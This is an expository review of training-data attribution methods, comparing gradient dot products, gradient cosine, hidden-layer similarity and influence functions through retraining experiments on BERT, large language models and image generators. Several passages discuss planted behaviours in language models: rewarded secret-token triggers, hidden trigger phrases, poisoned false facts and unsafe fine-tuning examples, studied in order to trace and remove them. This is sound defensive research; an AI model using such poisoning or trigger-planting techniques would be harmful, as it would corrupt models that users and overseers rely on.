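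The labels may also help Grad-Cos pass the model randomization test. If the query's label is predicted separately by each network, as the definition suggests, the trained and random networks usually rank training examples from different classes highest. Even a score that checked only whether a training example's label matches the query's predicted label would then have an average rank correlation of about zero. A correlation near zero is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness for Grad-Cos than for a hidden-layer score.

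### Normalising gradients in language models

The case for cosine similarity is stronger in language models, where a training example can be a single sentence or a long web page. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages used to train their 8-billion-parameter model. Their 5,415 queries were facts, such as which country a college is in. They divided each parameter's derivative by its typical size and compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers.

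| Measure | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank of a passage that states the fact | 0.003 | 0.252 |
| Queries with such a passage in the top ten | 1.5% | 39.3% |
| Change in the fact's probability after one training step on a retrieved passage | +0.04 points | +1.95 points |

Without normalisation, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages. Chang and colleagues sum the gradient over all the tokens of a passage, so longer passages tend to have larger gradient norms. Even if the tokens' gradients were unrelated, the norm would grow with the square root of the number of tokens.

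The last row of the table is surprising because Grad-Dot is supposed to estimate the effect of one small training step. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalisation removes noise. Another possible reason is that optimisers for language models often limit the size of each update, so a large gradient would have less effect than the formula assumes.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two scores on three fine-tuned models. One task was to find the unsafe examples, of which there were fewer than 100, among 10,000 harmless ones. A harder version added safe refusals that resembled the unsafe examples. Another task was to find the training texts behind a false claim, such as one that names Google in place of Microsoft. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the unsafe examples and the mean reciprocal rank for the false claims. Both measures have a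 maximum of 1.

| Model | Score | Unsafe examples | With similar refusals | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Grad-Dot | 0.522 | 0.326 | 0.768 |
| | Grad-Cos | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Grad-Dot | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.786 |
| | Grad-Cos | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Grad-Dot | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.303 |
| | Grad-Cos | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.970 |

Grad-Cos does best in every comparison of loss gradients, with by far its largest lead on false facts in the largest model. But hidden-layer similarity was better at finding unsafe examples on all three models, and an approximate influence function did better on false facts in Llama-3.2-1B, scoring 0.881.

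The result extends to choosing training data. *CompassPlay* (2026) trained a language model twice, scoring candidate problems by the dot product of gradients in one run and by their cosine similarity in the other. On problems unlike the training problems, the dot product did better until about step 160 of 200. Over the last quarter of training, cosine similarity was ahead by 3.0 percentage points on those problems and by 2.3 on problems similar to the training problems. The comparison used a single random seed, so these gaps could partly be chance. *Nexus* (2026) tried to raise the agreement between gradients during pretraining and found that the optimiser can increase the dot product by enlarging the gradients without making them agree, since multiplying the loss by k multiplies the dot product by k².

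### When the norm carries information

Normalising gradients discards their magnitude, which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, stress has a significant effect on how a model learns. But they also describe a "low-loss penalty", where examples the model predicts confidently always appear uninfluential because their gradients are small. By the end of training, these can include examples that mattered a great deal earlier but that the model has since learned.

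One remedy is to compare gradients at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. TracIn adds up the dot products from all the checkpoints. Unlike with a single checkpoint, the norm of the query's gradient then affects the ranking, because it differs between checkpoints and gives more weight to those where the loss on the query was high. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) therefore scales both gradients to length one at every checkpoint.

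In reinforcement learning, the norm can be so informative that the choice of score makes no difference. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer a nonsense word with a secret token by giving extra reward to some early responses that contained the token. The first three rows give the gradient search's precision in finding those responses in three training runs.

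| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the target gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Cosine similarity with the target gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Gradient norm alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The training method compares several responses to the same prompt, and if they all earn the same reward, they contribute no gradient. The extra reward made the responses earn different rewards, so a large gradient indicated the planted behaviour, whatever the gradient's direction. The search used one gradient for all the responses in each training step, so it could identify the steps that changed the model but not the responses responsible. When Nautiyal computed a gradient for each response and controlled for how fluent the text was, direction beat chance in two of the three runs, and norm beat chance in a different two.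 On a fresh sample of responses from one of the models, direction did no better than chance. Researchers who report that a gradient score works should therefore also report how well the norm does alone.

### What normalising does not repair

Cosine similarity removes the effect of a gradient's length, but the gradient's direction can reflect something other than the content of an example. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, a choice of four letters and JSON, so that they could change the task and the format separately. They computed gradients for 64 examples in each of the 35 combinations and corrected the average cosines for the noise within each dataset.

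Across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, different tasks in the same format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4, while the same questions in different kinds of format had a cosine of about 0. Shared answer tokens can't explain the similarity within a format, because Kim and colleagues left out the parameters of the vocabulary tables, and multiple-choice answers aligned whether the options were letters or numbers. Gradient similarity can therefore reflect the format, which the model did learn but which seldom needs explaining. A user who asks why a model chose option B may see unrelated multiple-choice questions.

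Kim and colleagues found the same bias in the published selections of LESS, which chooses training data by the cosine similarity between gradients. For a multiple-choice target, the share of examples with letter answers was 3.7 times as high in LESS's selections as in the pool.

Gradient cosine also requires choosing which parameters to include. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, had another model paraphrase 988 training examples for a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, then used gradient cosine to pick each original from five candidates with similar wording. With the full gradient, this identified the original 99.3% of the time. When the language model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt, the rate fell to 21.8%, against 20% by chance. Using gradients from only one type of weight matrix raised it to 25.6%, so including the other parameters can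 obscure the weak signal.

The second setting is closer to explaining a prediction, where the query is always the model's own output. A poor result there doesn't clearly show that the score failed, since the new answer may differ from the original in content and another training example may resemble it more. But a score can work almost perfectly on paraphrases and still do little better than chance on the text that a user wants explained.

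## Whether the retrieved examples shaped the prediction

A retrieved example can have the right class, subclass and even wording without affecting the prediction. To measure its effect, researchers remove it from the training set, train a new model and compare the two models' predictions.

### What removal depends on

For linear regression, an exact formula gives the result without retraining. Suppose the model predicts w·b for an example b, and training minimises the sum of squared errors. Let e be b's label minus its prediction, and let A be the sum of the matrices bbᵀ over all training examples. The leverage h = bᵀA⁻¹b lies between 0 and 1 and is high if few other examples resemble b. Removing b changes the prediction for a query q by

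−(qᵀA⁻¹b) e / (1 − h)

The factor qᵀA⁻¹b is a reweighted dot product, so the effect of removing b depends partly on its similarity to the query. But if the model fits b exactly, the error e is zero and removing b changes nothing, even if b is identical to the query. The sign of e also determines whether b raised or lowered the prediction. Comparing raw inputs or hidden layers leaves out this error.

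If the training set contains m copies of the query with varying labels, and all other examples are at right angles to them, the formula implies that removing one copy changes the prediction by −e/(m − 1). This change is as large as the copy's error when there are two copies, but only about 1% of it when there are a hundred, even though each copy is equally similar to the query in both cases.

Neural networks have no such exact formula, and retraining them adds noise, because two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds make somewhat different predictions. Removing one example often changes a prediction less than changing the seed does. Researchers therefore usually remove dozens or hundreds of examples at once and compare the result with that of removing the same number at random.

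### The three scores on BERT

Pezeshkpour and colleagues made an early direct comparison in 2021. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on SST, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 50 test inputs, they removed the highest-scoring training examples, retrained the model and measured the change in the probability of the originally predicted class, where a larger drop is better. The first three scores after the random baseline compare last hidden layers, and the others use only the gradients of the final linear layer.

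| Ranking | SST, top 50 | SST, top 500 | MNLI, top 50 | MNLI, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Cosine similarity | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Dot product | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Representer values | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |
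| Grad-Dot | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Grad-Cos | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |

With 500 examples removed, the similarity scores do about as well on SST as the influence function. No probability exceeds 1, so an average drop of 0.540 leaves the original class with an average probability of at most 0.460. At least some predictions must have flipped, and probably most did. Similarity in the hidden layer can therefore identify a group of examples that the prediction depends on.

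The evidence is weaker for smaller removals, which are closer to the one or few examples a user sees. On SST, removing the 50 nearest examples by Euclidean distance has no more effect than removing 50 at random. The random result has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the drops for cosine similarity and the dot product are only about two standard deviations beyond the random result.

The large removals may also make a score look good merely for finding examples of the right class. Removing 500 typical positive reviews may make the model less sure of any positive review, including ones that have little in common with those 500. A better baseline would remove 500 random examples of the predicted class.

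This may be why the dot product does well here, even though it retrieved many examples of the wrong class on some of the small networks. The architecture may also help, because a standard BERT classifier limits each value in this layer to between −1 and 1, as do the small text networks on which the dot product also did well.

The dot product also had the lowest correlations of the three measures in the model randomization test, at 0.005 on SST and −0.002 on MNLI. This is a weak reason to prefer it, because the other two had correlations of at most 0.056, so all three clearly depend on training. The influence function had a correlation of −0.296 on SST, so its ranking was partly the reverse of the random network's.

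Similarity search is much faster than influence functions. For one test sentence, an influence function took about five minutes over BERT's top five layers and less than a hundredth of a second when restricted to the last layer. A similarity search took less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

### Errors caused by word overlap

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also studied errors with a suspected cause. Models trained on MNLI tend to predict that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words. Such a model might predict that "the judge thanked the senator" follows from "the judge was thanked by the senator". The HANS dataset contains sentence pairs designed to expose this error.

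For HANS pairs that the model wrongly accepted, one experiment measured the word overlap between the two sentences of the top-ranked training pair. Random training pairs had an overlap of 0.40.

| Vectors | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Loss gradient | Not tested | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Separate encoder (Sentence-BERT) | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

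Sentence-BERT without fine-tuning on the task does no better than chance, so the overlap in the first row must reflect how the fine-tuned model represents the pairs, not just a general resemblance between the texts. A user who saw these pairs could suspect that the model relies on shared words, which the dot product would mostly hide.

The experiment did not test whether the retrieved pairs taught the model this habit. Testing this would require removing pairs with high overlap and checking whether the errors became rarer. How well the dot product performs also depends heavily on the test. It comes close to the best score when 500 SST examples are removed but barely beats chance here.

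### Shared class in larger language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama2 and Mistral models. They compared hidden-layer similarity with three estimates of influence: a plain gradient dot product and two approximate influence functions, LiSSA and DataInf. The table gives the share of queries whose top training example belonged to the expected group.

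| Task | Expected group | Llama2: similarity | Llama2: best influence estimate | Mistral: similarity | Mistral: best influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Same emotion, of 5 | 88.5% | 33.2% | 92.2% | 43.8% |
| Grammars | Same sentence change, of 10 | 100% | 39.0% | 100% | 54.1% |
| MathQA | Same problem type, of 10 | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Harmful requests | Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 97.7% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 21.2% |
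| Hidden triggers | Same trigger phrase, of 5 | 100% | 42.6% | 95.7% | 20.0% |

Li and colleagues specify in the appendix that the vectors come from the last token at the final layer. They do not name the score they used to compare the vectors, so the results can't be attributed to cosine similarity or any other score.

They also assume that the most influential examples come from the query's own class. In the emotion task, the model reads a text and outputs an emotion. The final layer's vector at the last token of the prompt determines the next word, so two sad texts should have similar vectors there, whichever training examples taught the model to recognise sadness. If the vectors for training examples also cover the answer, sad examples are even easier to match because they all end in the same word. The training set has 150 examples of each emotion. For a sad query, returning any sad example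 counts as correct, while returning an angry one counts as a failure, even though an angry text that the model struggled to distinguish from a sad one could have had more effect on the prediction.

The harmful requests give better evidence of causation. Llama2 complied with 0.5% of harmful test requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with 90.5% after fine-tuning on the mixture of harmless and harmful examples. The harmful examples, as a group, must therefore have caused most of the harmful answers. The search reliably finds a harmful example, but the experiment doesn't show which one affected a given answer, or whether any single one was necessary.

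Li and colleagues trained new models on the selected examples instead of on the rest of the training data. On the emotion and grammar tasks, models trained on examples selected by similarity were more accurate than models trained on examples selected by the influence methods. This shows that the examples selected by similarity are good training data, but the original model may not have relied on them, since other examples could have taught it the same thing.

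Jiao and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind, using each method to select 10,000 of 200,000 examples for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Selection by hidden-layer cosine scored 61.2% on general knowledge, 59.2% on mathematics and 65.9% on reasoning. Selection by gradient cosine did worse on all three benchmarks, with 58.4%, 57.8% and 65.5%. Random selection averaged 60.2%, 59.6% and 65.6%, so the similarity search gained little or nothing over picking examples at random.

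Li and colleagues argue that influence functions fail partly because they measure changes in a model's parameters, which need not match changes in its behaviour. In their experiments, harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved Llama2's parameters by about 0.13, but only harmful fine-tuning made the model comply. This is weak evidence, because influence functions also take the direction of the change into account. The two fine-tuned models were about 0.18 apart, which means their parameters moved at nearly right angles to each other, so the direction of the change did reflect the difference in behaviour.

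### Finding the source and removing it

The DATE-LM benchmark of Jiao and colleagues allows a direct comparison of retrieval with retraining. In its false-facts task, half of the training examples about each chosen entity contain a planted wrong answer. The queries are prompts to which the fine-tuned model consistently gives the planted answer. The researchers ranked the training examples, removed the top ten for each entity, retrained the model and counted how often it still gave the planted answer.

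The hidden-layer search uses cosine similarity at the last token. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. LESS is a version of gradient cosine that adjusts the gradients for the optimiser. In the table, a high reciprocal rank means a planted example appears near the top of the list. A low share of planted answers means removal worked.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B: reciprocal rank | Planted answers after removal | Llama-3.1-8B: reciprocal rank | Planted answers after removal |
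|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.683 | 22.2% | 0.826 | 27.3% |
| Hidden-layer cosine | 0.758 | 28.3% | 0.965 | 20.2% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.786 | 24.1% | 0.303 | 32.5% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.839 | 10.2% | 0.970 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.807 | 14.8% | 0.991 | 23.0% |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, hidden-layer cosine and Grad-Cos find planted examples almost equally well, with 62.5% and 62.6% of them in the top 50. Yet after the retrieved examples are removed, 20.2% of the planted answers remain for hidden-layer cosine and 1.0% for Grad-Cos. LESS has the highest reciprocal rank but leaves 23.0%. On Pythia-1B, a third model, the methods differ much less, with 13.3% remaining for hidden-layer cosine and 12.7% for Grad-Cos.

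These percentages exaggerate the effect of removal. The researchers selected prompts to which the model always gave the planted answer, so the share was 100% before retraining. Some of those answers would probably have changed in any retrained model, and the comparison doesn't include removing random examples. The differences between methods are more informative than the drop from 100%.

The contrast is sharper on FTRACE, an older benchmark. Each query asks for a true fact that ten training texts state. On the 8-billion-parameter model, BM25 has a reciprocal rank of 0.850 for those texts, compared with 0.500 for hidden-layer cosine and 0.010 for LESS. But when the model is retrained without a method's top ten examples, it answers 39.3% of the questions correctly for BM25, 40.0% for hidden-layer cosine and 29.3% for LESS. Removing LESS's examples therefore hurt accuracy most, although LESS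 almost never ranked a supporting text near the top. This may be because the model had already learned many of the facts in pretraining and didn't need the texts that state them. It is less clear what LESS selected instead.

The safety results are harder to interpret. Hidden-layer cosine was nearly perfect at finding unsafe training examples for the 8-billion-parameter model, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.989, compared with 0.627 for LESS. The researchers then removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained the model. The table shows how often the retrained models gave fully harmful answers to three sets of prompts.

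| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| With all unsafe examples | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Without hidden-layer cosine's top 30 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| With no unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

LESS appears to identify the more harmful examples, but two results suggest a lot of noise. Removing 30 unsafe examples found by cosine raised the JailbreakBench rate from 60.0% to 74.0%, and removing LESS's top 30 on ToxicChat made the model safer than training it with no unsafe examples at all. The prompt sets are also small (30, 10 and 30). Averaging each model's answers over five runs doesn't remove the variation between training runs.

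### Predicting the loss after retraining

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, tested scores on many random subsets instead of removing each method's favourites. Their measure, the linear datamodeling score, works as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. Record every model's loss on a test example.
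3. For each subset, add up the scores of its examples for that test example.
4. Compute the rank correlation between these sums and the models' results, counting a lower loss as a better result.
5. Average the correlation over the test examples.

For a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters, last-layer hidden states had an average correlation of 0.04 across four datasets. GTE-Small, a separate text encoder, had 0.08, and LoGra, an influence function that uses normalised gradients, had 0.18.

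Sun and colleagues also ran a version of the identical class test, using task type as the label for FLAN, source dataset for Tulu, and safe or unsafe for SafeRLHF. The next table compares the two tests. It includes AirRep, the researchers' own method, which adapts GTE-Small to predict the effects of retraining.

| Method | Test | FLAN | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small | Same label | 50.6% | 76.6% | 90.6% |
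| | Correlation with retraining | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.268 |
| LoGra | Same label | 85.4% | 86.0% | 83.2% |
| | Correlation with retraining | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.268 |
| AirRep | Same label | 86.4% | 88.2% | 87.2% |
| | Correlation with retraining | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.461 |

On Tulu, GTE-Small finds an example from the right source for more than three quarters of queries, but its scores are almost useless for predicting how a retrained model will perform. On SafeRLHF, it is better than AirRep at finding examples with the right label but much worse at predicting the results of retraining.

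The comparison is slightly unfair to similarity searches. An explanation uses only the top few examples, but the correlation depends on the sum over a whole subset, where thousands of small, irrelevant similarities can outweigh a few large ones. To allow for this, Sun and colleagues gave GTE-Small's highest scores more weight, but the improvement was marginal.

Changing the features helped much more. To train AirRep, the researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded the losses. They then adjusted the encoder so that its dot products ranked the subsets correctly. This alone raised the average correlation from 0.08 to 0.20, and learning to weight the examples within each subset raised it to 0.26. AirRep's training resembles the test, which gives it an advantage, although it was not trained on the evaluation datasets. A similarity search can therefore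 predict the results of retraining moderately well if its vectors are trained for that purpose.

### Whether the methods agree with one another

Schoenegger and Roth compared the rankings directly. Their 12 methods use four sources of information: loss gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks and scored 1,000 random training documents for each of the 35 combinations of model and task.

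They describe the rank correlation between gradient methods and separate embedding models as negligible, whereas Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found a modest correlation between gradients and hidden-layer similarity on BERT. The negligible correlation means that the choice between gradients and embeddings changes nearly the whole ranking. But a correlation between two methods can't show which of them is right, and the study that found this one involved no retraining.

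Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was often above 75% when both methods came from the same group. Across groups, only embeddings and word overlap exceeded 65%. Some gradient methods predicted well which document an influence function would rank higher, even though their average rank correlation with it was negligible. The researchers take this to mean that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

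The high accuracy and near-zero average correlation probably have another explanation. For a single query, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of random pairs in the same order, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. Agreement on 75% of pairs therefore means a correlation of 0.5, so agreement on random pairs also measures agreement on the full ranking. However, the test learns a separate rule for each query, and the rule can reverse the order, so the test can be accurate even when the rankings are opposed. Together, the two results suggest that the methods agree on some queries and rank examples in roughly opposite orders on others. This would be a serious disagreement for explanations, because the example at the top of one list would be near the bottom of the other.

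The researchers also read the nearest neighbours for 60 method-query pairs. Word overlap often matched documents that shared an instruction template. Gradients, hidden states and embeddings sometimes grouped examples by behaviour, for instance by matching refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. Such a match may be faithful to how the model responds, but a user who asked about one topic might not understand why the example appeared.

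### Image generators

Image generators don't predict a class, so researchers define influence by what the model can still produce without certain training images. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, call a set of training images influential if a model trained from scratch without them can't reproduce the generated image. Testing every possible set is impossible, so they make the model unlearn the generated image while preserving the rest of what it learned. They then check which training images it represents less well.

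In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) compared an improved version of this method with similarity searches, using a generator trained on about 100,000 captioned photos. The searches included ones based on CLIP, a pair of networks that match images with captions, and DINO, an image network trained without labels. Neither uses the generator's loss to measure similarity. For each of 110 generated images, the researchers removed the highest-ranked training images, retrained the generator from scratch and measured how much its loss on the generated image rose.

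| Method | Rise in loss, top 500 (×10⁻³) | Rise in loss, top 4,000 (×10⁻³) | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.51 | 3.47 | – |
| Pixels | 3.59 | 3.98 | 0.6 seconds |
| CLIP, captions | 3.82 | 5.52 | 0.01 seconds |
| CLIP, images | 4.18 | 6.44 | 0.01 seconds |
| DINO | 4.76 | 8.06 | 0.01 seconds |
| TRAK (gradients) | 5.18 | 7.05 | 3.8 minutes |
| DINO and CLIP captions, tuned | 5.28 | 9.35 | 0.02 seconds |
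| Improved unlearning | 5.83 | 10.70 | 2.3 hours |

Removing 4,000 random images raises the loss no more than removing 500, so the rise from random removal probably comes from retraining itself. With that rise subtracted, DINO achieves 54% of the effect of unlearning with 500 images and 63% with 4,000, while pixel similarity achieves 3% and 7%. Pixel similarity's result with 500 images is within the margin of error of random removal, which fits its poor performance on CIFAR10 photos.

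DINO does fairly well without using the generator, probably because the generator learns what a skier or a bus looks like only from the training images, so images with similar content tend to matter. DINO can therefore predict part of what a typical model depends on, but like a pixel search, it can't explain why two models differ.

The tuned search works much like AirRep. Wang and colleagues used unlearning to rank training images for about 5,000 generated ones, then trained a small network to transform the DINO and CLIP vectors so that their cosine similarities reproduced the rankings. The tuned version achieves 76% and 81% of the effect of unlearning, in a fraction of a second. Retraining Stable Diffusion, a much larger generator, would have taken too much computation, so the researchers could only compare the search with the unlearning rankings. Those results show that the tuned search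 reproduces the rankings, but they don't establish that either method identifies the training images that influenced the output.

### Evidence about the score itself

Most of these studies changed the vectors or the whole method, and few compared scores on the same vectors.

| Study | Scores on hidden layers or embeddings | Scores on loss gradients | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | All three | Dot product and cosine | Without the top examples |
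| Jiao and colleagues | Cosine | Dot product and cosine | Without the top examples, or on selected ones |
| Li and colleagues | One, not named | Dot product | On selected examples |
| Sun and colleagues | One per method | One per method | On random subsets |
| Schoenegger and Roth | Dot product | Dot product and cosine | None |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | One per set of features | One per method | Without the top examples |

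Only the BERT study compares all three scores on hidden layers by retraining the model without the retrieved examples, and no score is consistently best. Euclidean distance has the largest effect when 500 SST examples are removed, cosine similarity when 500 MNLI examples are removed, and the dot product when 50 MNLI examples are removed.

For gradients, the evidence is mixed. In the false-facts task, removing the examples retrieved by Grad-Cos was more effective than removing those retrieved by Grad-Dot on all three models. With BERT, the two methods had similar effects on SST, but on MNLI, removing 500 examples had a much larger effect with Grad-Dot (−0.446) than with Grad-Cos (−0.279). Grad-Dot tends to retrieve examples with large errors, and removing hundreds of those may change the model's predictions for almost any input. Such examples would influence the prediction but explain it poorly.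 Measuring the effect of the same removal on unrelated queries would show whether the influence is specific to that prediction.

The similarity score may also partly explain the low correlation for hidden states in the AirRep study. Sun and colleagues describe representation methods in general as dot products between embeddings. If they scored the Qwen2.5 hidden states this way without normalising them, a few dominant coordinates may have determined the result, as Parupudi found for two models of the same family. Repeating the test with centred or standardised vectors would show how much of the low correlation comes from the representation.
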